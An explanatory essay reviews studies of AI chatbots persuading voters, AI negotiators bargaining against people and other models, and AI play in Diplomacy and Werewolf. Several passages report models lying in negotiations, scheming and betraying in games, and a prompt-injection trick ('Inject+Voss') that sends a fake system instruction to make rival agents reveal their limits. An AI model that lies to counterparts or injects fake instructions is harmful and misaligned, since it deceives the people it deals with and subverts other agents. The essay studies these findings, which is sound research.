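Most people have thought much more about who should be president than about a particular policy. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether AI could change voters' preferences between candidates. Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland had similar results.

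Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that chatbots moved American participants by about 2 to 3 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The effect was larger among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate, and larger in conversations about policy than in those about personality. About a third of it remained a month later. By comparison, they put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

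The researchers ran a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Support moved by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group, according to the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article. The measure was new to most voters and had no party label, while almost everyone already had a view of Trump. Field experiments on ordinary campaigning also found ballot measures easier to influence than general elections. An AI persuader would therefore be most useful in the contests voters know least about, such as referendums, primaries and local races.

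Such a shift doesn't necessarily change any votes. If every Harris supporter moved from 100 to 97, nobody would switch, so one of *Nature*'s referees asked about people who had crossed the middle of the scale. Another noted that people who choose to spend time with a chatbot may be easier to persuade than others.

No human persuaders took part, so these experiments show that AI can move voters, but not that it does so better than people. The comparison with advertising relies on other studies, with different participants and methods. These experiments do support the earlier finding about accuracy. The researchers told the chatbots to stick to facts, but in all three countries the ones supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others.

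### Campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested chatbots and a human-made advertisement in the same experiment, with 12,988 Americans recruited in August 2025. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition. Others discussed the same proposal with one of four chatbots.

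The video raised the share of people supporting the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. The debater experiments measured changes in points on a slider, so their effects aren't comparable with these. The researchers had also planned to test an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but participants saw a blank page because of a technical fault. The researchers instead used the result of an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. On that basis, the advertisement raised opposition by 5.9 points and the chatbots by 13.6.

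This result can help a campaign decide how to spend its money, but it doesn't show that AI is better at making advertisements. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words over seven exchanges, while a one-minute video has room for about 150. A skilled human given the same conversation might also have beaten the video. Chatbots also need people to reply, whereas an advertisement can reach people who came to watch something else.

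Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November 2025 with newer chatbots and no human comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive, with an effect of 18.7 percentage points, and Grok 4 the least, with 11.8. This 6.9-point gap was about as large as the gap between chatbot and video in the immigration test.

Their results also complicate the idea that AI persuades through facts. They told half the chatbots simply to persuade and the other half to use information. Overall, the instruction to use information did no better. It seemed to help Claude but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Chatbots that cited more sources and numbers were hardly more persuasive, while those that suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, were much more persuasive. But the persuasion may have prompted the suggestions, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest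 a phone call to someone who is already starting to agree.

These findings don't contradict the experiment that slowed the AI down, because writing at length differs from citing sources. But they make it less certain that the AI's edge came from the number of facts it gave. A long reply can also answer more objections or show more interest in the listener.

It is also unclear whether AI gains much from tailoring its arguments to each person. The GPT-4 debates suggested that personal details helped a lot, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This weakens the argument that an AI could win over almost anyone by choosing the style that suits them. However, the models in these studies had only a few facts about each person, far fewer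 than a friend would have.

### Professional political writers

Much political persuasion consists of finished text, such as speeches, leaflets and fundraising letters. The best comparison of AI with professionals so far is *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Eight consultants from American political firms wrote messages of under 200 words on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged, and GPT-4 wrote messages on the same subjects. The study had 4,955 American participants, who each read three messages from one source or, in the control group, none.

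GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.0 points when arguing for a statement and 2.4 points when arguing against it. The researchers told GPT-4 to write about 187 words, the average length of the consultants' messages, so it couldn't win by writing more. It also couldn't adapt its arguments during a conversation. This makes the result a better test of writing skill than the contests between chatbots and people typing against the clock.

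GPT-4's advantage came entirely from right-wing messages. It argued more persuasively than the consultants that elections are rigged, that deportations are a good solution and that vaccine mandates are a bad one. The two were about equally persuasive on the left-wing side of the same issues. All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. They may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe, although their right-wing messages were no shorter. The fairest reading is that GPT-4 equalled professionals writing for their own side.

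That is a good result for a model that OpenAI released in early 2023, but the humans were not working under normal conditions. Consultants more often write slogans or whole speeches than short essays, and they may spend weeks on a message with colleagues. The experiment also used only 18 human messages, three for each side of each issue, so one or two bad ones could have affected the results. Readers couldn't tell who had written what, and a quarter of those who saw only human messages thought an AI had written them.

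*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* compared AI with well-known politicians. Researchers had a language model answer audience questions from the BBC programme *Question Time* as if it were the people on the panel, then showed the real and invented answers to a representative sample of 948 people in Britain. Participants rated the invented answers higher for authenticity, relevance and coherence, but the study did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's mind. The panellists had also been speaking live in front of an audience, and spoken answers often look clumsy on the page. A good speechwriter would probably also have been rated above them.

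Nobody seems to have tested a current model against leading speechwriters or advertising copywriters who had their usual time, colleagues and chances to try out drafts on an audience. Such a test would be cheap compared with recruiting world champion debaters. It would need to cover more than policy arguments, because a speechwriter also has to know what a particular politician can say convincingly and which promises will cause trouble with the party a month later.

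## Deal-making: AI against human negotiators

A negotiator, unlike a persuader, can change the proposal as well as what the other side thinks of it. This is often necessary because the other side has good reasons to refuse the first version. AI has a mixed record in negotiations against people. GPT-5 did better than business students at haggling over a price, but not at negotiating a job offer with several terms. These tests were much smaller than the persuasion tests, and the human opponents were less distinguished.

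### Dividing value and creating it

A negotiator's reservation price is the worst price they would accept before walking away, and it depends on what they could get elsewhere. Suppose the seller of a house would take as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Any price between those limits, a range called the zone of possible agreement, leaves both better off than no deal. At $228,000, the seller gains $3,000 and the buyer gains $7,000, so the seller gets 30% of the $10,000 in value the deal creates. A more skilled seller can push the price up, but only at the buyer's expense. If the seller's reservation price were $240,000, there would be no zone of possible agreement and both should walk away.

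Negotiators can also create value when there is more than one issue. Suppose a finance minister needs a small party's votes to pass a budget. The party's leader values getting a full hospital grant at 80 points and avoiding a fuel tax at 40. The minister values getting the full fuel tax at 80 points and avoiding the grant at 40. Without a deal, each can get 50 points some other way.

| Terms | Leader's points | Minister's points | Joint gain over no deal |
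|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Half the grant, half the tax | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Full grant, full tax | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Full grant, three-quarters of the tax | 90 | 60 | 50 |

Splitting the difference on both issues gains each side only 10 points. If each side gives way on the issue it cares less about, both gain 30. In the last row, the leader pushes harder and gains 40, but the joint gain shrinks. A tough bargainer can therefore gain more from a deal that creates less total value, so researchers measure the total value and each side's share separately.

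The two aims also conflict during the talks. To find the best trade, the leader has to let the minister know that she cares most about the hospital, but he can then demand more in return for it.

### GPT-5 against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapted exercises from MBA negotiation courses. The two sides exchanged up to six rounds of typed messages, and each side's instructions set out what every possible term was worth to it. The human negotiators were students at an elite American business school who had just taken, or were finishing, a negotiation course. In some sessions, GPT-5 had a scaffold that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round.

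| Exercise | Negotiators | Sessions analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property sale, price only | Students against GPT-5 | 68 | GPT-5 took 60.3% of the value, students 39.7% |
| Job offer, several terms | Students against GPT-5 with the scaffold | 40 | Students took 53.8%, GPT-5 46.2% |
| A similar job offer | Students against each other | 23 | 87.4% of the possible value created |
| The same job offer | GPT-5 against itself | 20 without the scaffold, 20 with it | 96.0% without the scaffold, 97.0% with it |

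GPT-5 won the property exercise with or without the scaffold, but it always played the buyer against student sellers. If the exercise favours buyers, some of GPT-5's lead may come from its role. Repeating the exercise with the roles reversed would show whether it does.

The first job exercise is a cleaner test because the researchers assigned the roles at random. The students did slightly better, but chance could easily have produced the difference. Zhu and colleagues stress that the students failed to beat GPT-5 despite a whole course and coaching on this kind of problem just beforehand, but GPT-5 didn't beat the students either. Forty sessions are too few to rule out a modest advantage for either side.

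The last two rows are about creating value. GPT-5 found better packages than the students did, but it was negotiating with a copy of itself. Two copies have the same habits and may guess each other's priorities more easily than a stranger's. Even under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.5 did significantly worse than the students, creating 80.0% of the possible value, though the scaffold raised this to 90.3%.

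Zhu and colleagues cite research by Herbst and Schwarz which found that trained students perform about as well as professional negotiators. If so, GPT-5 is roughly at professional level in short typed exercises. That is still some way below the best humans, since a semester's course is unlikely to produce many negotiators as good as Lyndon Johnson.

The researchers also ran negotiations between different AI systems and had language models judge how often each one lied. Grok 4 had a lie rate of about 11% and Gemini 3 Pro about 40%. Lying was often more common in haggling over price, where a claim about a rival offer is hard to check. Systems that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share, while systems with better reputations tended to get a slightly smaller one. Each exercise was a single deal, so a system that lied did not risk losing later deals.

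### Bargaining by offers alone

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied bargaining without conversation in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Groups of three players traded coloured chips. Everyone valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had a private value, between 10 cents and $1, for every other colour. A player who valued blue chips at 20 cents could profitably sell them to one who valued them at 90 cents, but neither knew the other's value. Each player made three offers, which the others could only accept or refuse.

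The researchers recruited 216 Americans online and paid them what they gained from trading. They gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of Bayesian agents, programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent begins with every possible set of values for the other players and rules some out after each response. If a player gives up two red chips for two green ones, for example, the agent rules out every set in which a red chip is worth 50 cents or more to that player. It then makes the offer with the highest expected profit for itself.

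In the version with three colours, the human groups achieved 59% of the highest possible joint gain and the GPT-4o groups 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%, depending on the version, and the Bayesian agents 74% to 80%. So humans were not close to the limit, and the Bayesian agents, which did not use language, did better than both humans and language models. However, they had the advantage of fixed rules and known odds, which a party whip never has.

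Humans and GPT-4o gained about the same amount but behaved very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair even when the chips are worth different amounts. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. It also tended to commit its chips early, so it sometimes couldn't take a better offer later. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave and had many offers refused.

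Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o would do against people. It might do badly, because a generous negotiator does well among other generous negotiators, but a tougher opponent could keep accepting its gifts and give little back. Qian and colleagues raise this danger. A party leader choosing an AI negotiator would need to know how it behaves with hostile opponents, and its results against friendly ones could be misleading.

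### Do better models make better deals?

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its weaknesses matter less if newer models bargain better. Two studies seem to disagree about whether they do.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used the house sale described above, with a zone of possible agreement from $225,000 to $235,000. In an earlier dataset, pairs of people typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. The researchers had four OpenAI models each play both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini typically settled at $225,000, the best possible price for the buyer. When playing the seller, some models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, although they were instructed not to.

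The models also adapted poorly when the researchers changed the two sides' alternatives and deadlines. GPT-4o-mini still typically sold for $225,000 when the seller was stronger. GPT-4.1-nano, with details of the house in its instructions, typically settled at $235,000 even when the buyer was stronger. The models rarely asked questions or listened for what the other side needed, as people often did. Shah and colleagues concluded that negotiating ability "does not improve with better models".

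Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that more capable AI models negotiate better. They ran 9,840 negotiations between AI systems, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew how much demand to expect negotiated a quantity and a payment with a seller who didn't. The most capable models captured 98.9% of the possible gains, compared with 91.0% for the least capable group. The weaker models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

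Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Shah and colleagues tested only small, cheap ones, so their results are weak evidence of how a much better model would perform. The gap between generations can be very large. A model that can't add up the value of an offer will struggle to negotiate, however well it writes, and in the exercises that Zhu and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 got its calculations right only 5.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% for GPT-5.

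The tasks also differed. In the house sale, agreeing on any price acceptable to both sides produces the same total gain of $10,000, so a better model playing both sides can't increase it. In the supply contract, choosing a better quantity can make both sides richer, so a better model can increase the total gain. The house sale is still a reasonable test of whether a model notices who is in the stronger position, and these small models mostly failed it.

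Greater ability had much less influence over who got the larger share. In Liang and Xu's experiment, most of the explained variation in shares came from how patient each side was, meaning how much of the deal's value it would keep if agreement took longer. A side that loses less by waiting has less reason to give way. Shares also varied with the company that made the model. When the same model played both roles, buyers got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models.

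These results support part of the sceptics' case. A very capable system may find nearly all the value in a deal and still get a poor share because its side can't wait. A government that must pass its budget by Friday is in that position whoever negotiates for it. But a good negotiator can reduce the pressure of a deadline, for instance by finding another party to talk to, and the experiment didn't allow that. The experiment also had no human players, so it shows that AI systems differ from each other but not whether any of them is better than people.

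### Warmth, toughness and tricks

The largest comparison of negotiating styles is a competition that MIT researchers organised in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) first described it. Participants wrote instructions for an AI negotiator, and every negotiator then faced every other one. The latest count is 182,812 negotiations with instructions from 286 people, which Liang and Xu cite from the paper's 2026 version. All the negotiators ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions.

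The negotiators bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side) and dominance (how firmly the negotiator pressed its own interests). Warm negotiators reached agreement more often but got a smaller share when they did. Dominant negotiators got a larger share when they reached agreement.

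Warm negotiators can still score higher on average while getting less from each deal, because they close more deals. Suppose a warm negotiator closes 90% of its deals and gets 45 points from each, for an average of 40.5 points. A ruthless one that gets 60 points from each deal but closes only 60% of them averages 36. In the negotiations over several issues, warm negotiators did come out ahead overall. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a negotiator called "The Art of the Deal", which was told to win by ruthless tactics and did badly because its opponents kept walking away. "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport and then using what it had learned to get as much as it could.

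Participants chose their own instructions, so the warm instructions may have been better in other ways too. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. Johnson, for example, could bully senators who had nobody else to go to.

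Some tactics that worked against AI negotiators would be useless against a person. A negotiator called "Inject+Voss" sent its opponents a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening bid to their final one, and promised that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answers. Many models are trained to follow instructions, and the opponents often gave their positions away. The trick helped Inject+Voss claim a lot of value, but its opponents rated it among the worst negotiators to deal with.

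This weakness could be serious for an AI that represents a politician. Its instructions might contain the smallest concession she would accept, and her rivals would have good reason to try to extract it. Newer models may resist such tricks better, but a single successful attempt would still reveal her limit.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared thoroughly before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, an advantage that should carry over to human opponents. It worked through its goals, the importance of each issue, when to walk away and what the other side probably wanted. Negotiation teachers have recommended this for decades, but busy people often skip it. AI may also have an advantage in temperament. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) argue in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that people find it hard to be very warm and very firm at once, while an AI can keep up both and start the next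 meeting unaffected by an unpleasant one. They add that the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to an AI's warmth as they do to a human's.

### When people know they are bargaining with an AI

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Osaka. Two players took turns making offers on how to divide 100 points, over at most three stages, and played ten rounds with changing partners. The first player's points were worth 60% of their original value at the second stage and 36% at the third, while the second player's were worth 40% and 16%. If the players hadn't agreed by the end of the third stage, both got nothing.

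A second player who cared only about money would accept a very poor opening offer. At the third stage, the first player could demand nearly all 100 points, worth 36 to him after the delay. At the second stage, she would therefore have to offer him 60 points, also worth 36 to him, leaving her 40, worth only 16 to her after the delay. So at the first stage she should accept anything above 16. In earlier experiments with games like this, people often turned down low offers they considered unfair, even when refusing cost them money.

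Some participants in Osaka bargained with another person and some with an AI based on GPT. In a third version, the AI's earnings could go to another participant. People offered more to a human than to an AI, and they didn't offer the AI significantly more when someone might benefit from its earnings. Without a human beneficiary, they were about as likely to accept an unfair offer from the AI as from a person. When there could be one, they were more willing to accept unfair offers from the AI, and agreements came sooner.

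The third version of the experiment is closest to politics, because an AI negotiating for a party or a union always has a human beneficiary. Its results suggest that people may offer such an AI less than they would offer a human representative, but may put up with more from it. A negotiator could avoid the lower offers by having the AI write messages for a human to send. In the experiment, though, the beneficiary was another participant, and a legislator might feel less kindly towards the opposition than participants felt towards each other.

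Other experiments that Fu and colleagues describe had mixed results. Erlei and colleagues found that many people would give up money to face a human instead of an AI. In Chen and Huang's experiment, people playing retailers bargained with AI suppliers, and in most versions the results resembled those between humans. The AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange offers.

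### What political deals add

None of these experiments put an AI up against a diplomat, a whip or a professional negotiator, so they can't show whether AI is better than the best human deal-makers. In real negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began using AI in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. This shows that AI can help with a large number of contracts, but not whether it would get better terms than Walmart's best negotiator on an important one. A doctoral student writing in USC ICT's *Are AI Negotiators Effective?* thinks the real challenge is high-stakes talks, such as labour agreements and diplomacy, where trust and ambiguity matter more.

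In the experiments, software recorded each deal and calculated its value. Much of a political deal is an unwritten promise, which the two sides sometimes leave vague on purpose. Suppose the finance minister promises the party leader a cabinet post next year, worth 40 points to her. If his record makes her 90% sure he will keep his word, the promise is worth 36 points today. If an AI with no record makes the same offer and she gives it a 50% chance, the promise is worth only 20. The AI would have to offer more to get the same agreement, or persuade the minister to make the promise himself. AI systems have had some practice with unenforceable promises in the board game Diplomacy, but a broken promise there can only lose a player the game.

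Politicians also deal with the same people for years. Suppose a lie adds 5 points to one deal but has a 10% chance of being discovered, and discovery would lose the liar ten later deals worth 20 points each. The expected loss is 20 points, so the lie would hurt the liar on average, although it would help in a negotiation that happens only once. An AI may have more to lose, because people who catch one copy lying may stop trusting all of them. For the same reason, thousands of copies could together build a record of honesty much faster than any politician.

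When the issues under negotiation don't offer a good trade, negotiators can add a side payment, such as one of Johnson's favours. An AI might be very good at thinking of these, but it can offer only what the person it represents has to give, and some payments that are normal between companies are bribes between legislators. An AI that looked for the most valuable deal without understanding this could propose an illegal one, and the person it represents could go to prison.

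Finally, negotiators usually have to win approval for the deal from people who aren't in the room. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in 1988. Suppose the party leader's members will reject any budget deal that gives her fewer than 70 points. Splitting the difference would give her 60, which is better than the 50 she would get with no deal, but her party would vote it down. Trading the grant for the tax would give her 80 and could pass.

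Difficult members can also make her position stronger. If the minister believes they will accept nothing below 90, he may give up a quarter of the tax to save his budget. Whether he believes it depends on her reputation and on what he hears from her colleagues, which an AI negotiating for her would find hard to control. The AI would also have to know their true minimum, 70, and keep it from him.

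## Coalition building: games, mediation and groups of AI agents

Two negotiators can stop once both prefer the deal to no deal. A coalition builder also has to consider people the deal leaves out, because an outsider can offer any member a better deal. Researchers have seldom tested language models on this problem. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) quotes an acknowledgement in earlier work that groups of two or three agents were too small for studying coalitions. Most of the evidence comes from board games, and in many of those the AI systems played only each other.

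### Why any majority can come apart

A coalition builder has to find a group large enough to win, divide the gains so that nobody can lure a member away with a better offer, and make the members' promises believable. For example, a government might need 51 votes in a 100-seat parliament where Red has 45 seats, Blue has 35 and Green has 20. No party can govern alone, but any two can, since even the two smallest have 55 seats together. Green therefore has as much bargaining power as Red, although it has fewer than half as many seats.

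The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts how many winning groups would lose if a given party left. In this parliament, any two parties form a winning group, and so do all three together. Each party is essential to the two pairs it belongs to but not to the group of three, so each has a third of the power.

Equal power makes it very hard to divide the gains. Suppose there are twelve ministries to hand out and each party wants as many as possible. Red and Blue start by sharing them roughly in proportion to their seats.

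| Offer | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and Blue agree | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Green outbids Red for Blue's support | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Red outbids Blue for Green's support | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Blue outbids Green for Red's support | 7 | 5 | 0 |

After three rival offers, the parties are back where they began. No division of the twelve ministries is safe from every rival offer, so even a superintelligent AI couldn't find one that is. Each party belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' totals always add up to 24, and at least one pair holds eight ministries or fewer. Those two parties could vote together and split all twelve between them.

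Real coalitions often last for years anyway. Voters may punish a party that changes sides, and Blue may dislike Green's policies more than it likes ministries. Looking ahead also helps keep coalitions together. If Red and Blue have six ministries each, Green can tempt Blue with seven, but that leaves Green with five, and Red could then win Green over with six. Blue would end up with nothing, so a cautious Blue stays with Red. A good coalition builder makes sure Blue considers Red's possible counteroffer.

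The members must also trust each other to keep their promises, which often fall due at different times. If Blue votes for Red's budget in spring in return for electoral reform in autumn, Red needs Blue much less once the budget has passed. Red could reassure Blue by giving it the ministry that will draft the reform. That would be more convincing than another promise, because it would make it harder for Red to break the deal.

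### Cicero's games against people

The board game Diplomacy involves all of this. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins. Armies and fleets can support another player's units, so players need allies. Each turn they talk privately in pairs, then all submit their moves at the same time, and they are free to break their promises.

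Meta's AI system Cicero combined a planning module with a language model. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Science*, December 2022) describes how the two worked together.

The planning module first predicted every player's moves. It started from what people usually did in similar positions after similar conversations, then adjusted for what would benefit each player. In simplified form, the predicted chance of a move was proportional to h × e^(v/λ), where h is how often people make the move, v is its value to the player, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human habit.

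Suppose 80% of people who have just promised support would give it and 20% would attack instead, and that attacking is worth one point more. The predicted chance of support is about 60% with λ at 1, and about 35% with λ at 0.5, which gives self-interest more weight. Cicero relied less on a promise when the player who made it would gain by breaking it, but it never explicitly judged whether a message was a lie.

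The module then chose a move for Cicero and a move to suggest to the other player. It picked the suggestion that was best for Cicero among those the other player was likely to follow. A fairly small language model, trained on messages from about 40,000 online games, turned the two moves into a message. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message.

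This is close to the honest broker in the market-making argument, who looks for actions that benefit both sides. In one test game, Cicero was playing France and wanted Tunis, which Turkey refused to give up. Cicero pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. When Turkey objected that both were impossible, Cicero explained which fleet movements would work, and Turkey agreed. One of the paper's authors was playing Turkey, so the example illustrates the method but isn't evidence of how often it worked.

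Better evidence comes from 40 games that Cicero played anonymously in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An equal share among seven players would be about 14%. Cicero ranked second of the 19 participants who played at least five games, and won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants. Nobody in the league identified it as an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion afterwards.

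Cicero was a strong player by human standards, but one regular in the league did better. The league allowed only five minutes per negotiation round, which suits a machine that reads and writes quickly. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that longer negotiations would be harder for it, because people discuss more complicated plans when they have time. Cicero also considered only how a message would affect the current turn, not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game, and a human operator who did the same would soon lose allies.

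### How much Cicero's messages mattered

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used another 24 games to test whether Cicero won by talking well or by moving its pieces well. The human players came from Diplomacy forums and had been told that a computer was playing. Each game had two to four of them, and copies of Cicero filled the other places.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games by chance. Whichever of the seven powers it played, it also finished with more supply centres, on average, than humans playing that power. The gap was large for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and small for Italy (4.1 against 3.9).

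To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their planned moves before each round of talks and took Cicero's plans from its planning module. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the other player then made a suggested move that hadn't been in their original plan.

| Persuader | Success rate with humans | Success rate with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

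Humans were about twice as good as Cicero at changing another human's plans. However, by the end of a game, people could usually tell which players were Cicero, so some may have rejected its arguments because they came from a computer. The software that found suggestions in the messages also made mistakes, though about four in five of the successes it reported were real.

People trusted Cicero less than it deserved. They suspected a lie in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. Yet the software found broken commitments in only 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans, and in 1.5% of humans' messages to each other. These figures are rough, because about half of the broken commitments it reported were false alarms. People also lied to Cicero more often, marking about 5% of their own messages to it as lies, compared with about 2% of those to other people. Wongkamjan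 and colleagues think this is because people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

If that's right, an AI coalition builder may need to be able to punish people who cheat it, or at least remember them. And if people don't notice that an AI keeps its promises, doing so may help it less than the market-making argument assumes. But a game lasts about three hours, which leaves little time to earn a reputation.

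The researchers also had Cicero play 180 games against itself, with three of the seven copies able to send messages. Being able to discuss moves gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing France instead of an average power gained 2.8. This shows that Cicero didn't need to talk to beat copies of itself, but talking may still have helped with humans, who are harder for it to predict.

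Cicero had some political skill, because strategy and political skill overlap in Diplomacy. The planning module that moved its armies also chose which ally to approach and what to offer, and a party leader needs that kind of judgement too. But Cicero couldn't bring round players who had other plans. It could make up for that by capturing territory, which a party leader can't do.

A player can also build an alliance without saying anything. Meta's Diplodocus, another system from 2022, played a version of the game in which nobody can send messages. An expert player quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) thought it "really pushed the skill ceiling". When Diplodocus played Germany, which people usually run as a land power, it often built up a navy. This committed it so heavily to one alliance that the moves alone were a strong pitch to the ally it wanted. The expert now uses a milder version of this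 strategy, because the full one still feels "uncomfortably committal". Diplodocus made its intentions believable by committing itself, as Red could by giving Blue a ministry. Good human players had mostly avoided such commitments.

### Newer models against people

Cicero and Diplodocus were built for one game. Today's general-purpose models write far better than Cicero did, but nobody seems to have tested one in a similar league against strong human players. The newer games with human players are mostly versions of Werewolf or Mafia, in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and know their teammates. The other players have to work out whom to trust and vote out the hostile team, which tries to turn them against each other.

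*CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports games of Werewolf between people and AI agents. Humans won 45.2% of the time, while a simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting won 20.0%. The agent received an average of 3.45 votes per game out of a possible five, and the humans 0.31. The agent was a baseline that the researchers were trying to improve on, so its poor results are weak evidence of how well AI could play. When AI agents played only each other, the werewolves won much more often than the villagers. The werewolves have an advantage in any such game because they know who is on which side, but the researchers attribute the size of the gap mainly to the agents' difficulty in weighing incomplete information.

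In *MultiMind* (2025), eight volunteers each played ten short games of Werewolf with four AI players. The agent built for the study tried to work out what other players believed about it and to say whatever would make them least suspicious. It won more often than the other AI agents and drew the fewest votes from humans. But the volunteers had only just learned the rules, and fooling them is much easier than fooling a chief whip. *Time to Talk* (2025) is closer to a real meeting. Each of its 21 Mafia games had one AI agent among six or more people, and everyone could write at any time, so the agent had to decide when to speak as well as what to say. We can't conclude much about expert players from such small experiments, and neither involved people who build coalitions for a living.

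### Newer models against each other

Games without human players are much cheaper to run. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested general language models with no special training in Diplomacy. Each model played France in 20 games, with the same small model, Devstral-Small, playing the other six powers. Larger models generally scored higher. The models made promises, schemed and betrayed each other without being trained to, but 6% to 14% of their orders broke the rules.

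OpenAI's o3 was unusual because the other powers stayed friendly toward it even when it had a large army, but this didn't help it much. With negotiation, it scored about the same as Kimi-K2, another strong model. Without negotiation, it scored 3.1 points more, on a scale that combines survival, territory and early victory. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, this made it a good ally but less effective at conquest. Most voters would prefer a coalition partner like that, but a party leader who wants an AI to win at any cost might not.

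The researchers also set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument, and shifted allegiances more than twice as far. But the model being persuaded was always Mistral-Small, which is small and easily fooled.

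Instructions made a large difference too. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with the basic instructions and nine of ten when told forcefully to attack.

Models can also improve by studying their own games. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), which had no human players, DeepSeek-V3.1 kept written notes on its games and developed increasingly elaborate methods of deception. Such notes could help an operator who faces the same opponents every week, but a model could also learn tricks from them that work only on other models.

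*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 4,000 games between humans to find out which tactics work on people. Players who discussed specific moves gained more supply centres (a correlation of .24), as did those who built rapport (.20) or gave reasons (.18). The causation may partly run the other way, since a player whose alliance is going well has more to discuss and more reason to be friendly. Three fairly small language models, writing replies in the same situations, gave less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training on successful human messages made the models' style more human, but the researchers didn't test whether it helped them win games.

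### The Habermas Machine

Players in Diplomacy look for allies against other players, while a mediator looks for something everyone can accept. Google DeepMind built a mediation system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested it on small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage.

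Each member of a group first wrote an opinion. The machine used these opinions to draft a group statement, the members criticised the draft, and the machine revised it. To train the machine, the researchers collected people's ratings of statements over several rounds. They used the ratings to build a model that predicts approval, then adjusted the machine to write statements that the whole group would rate highly.

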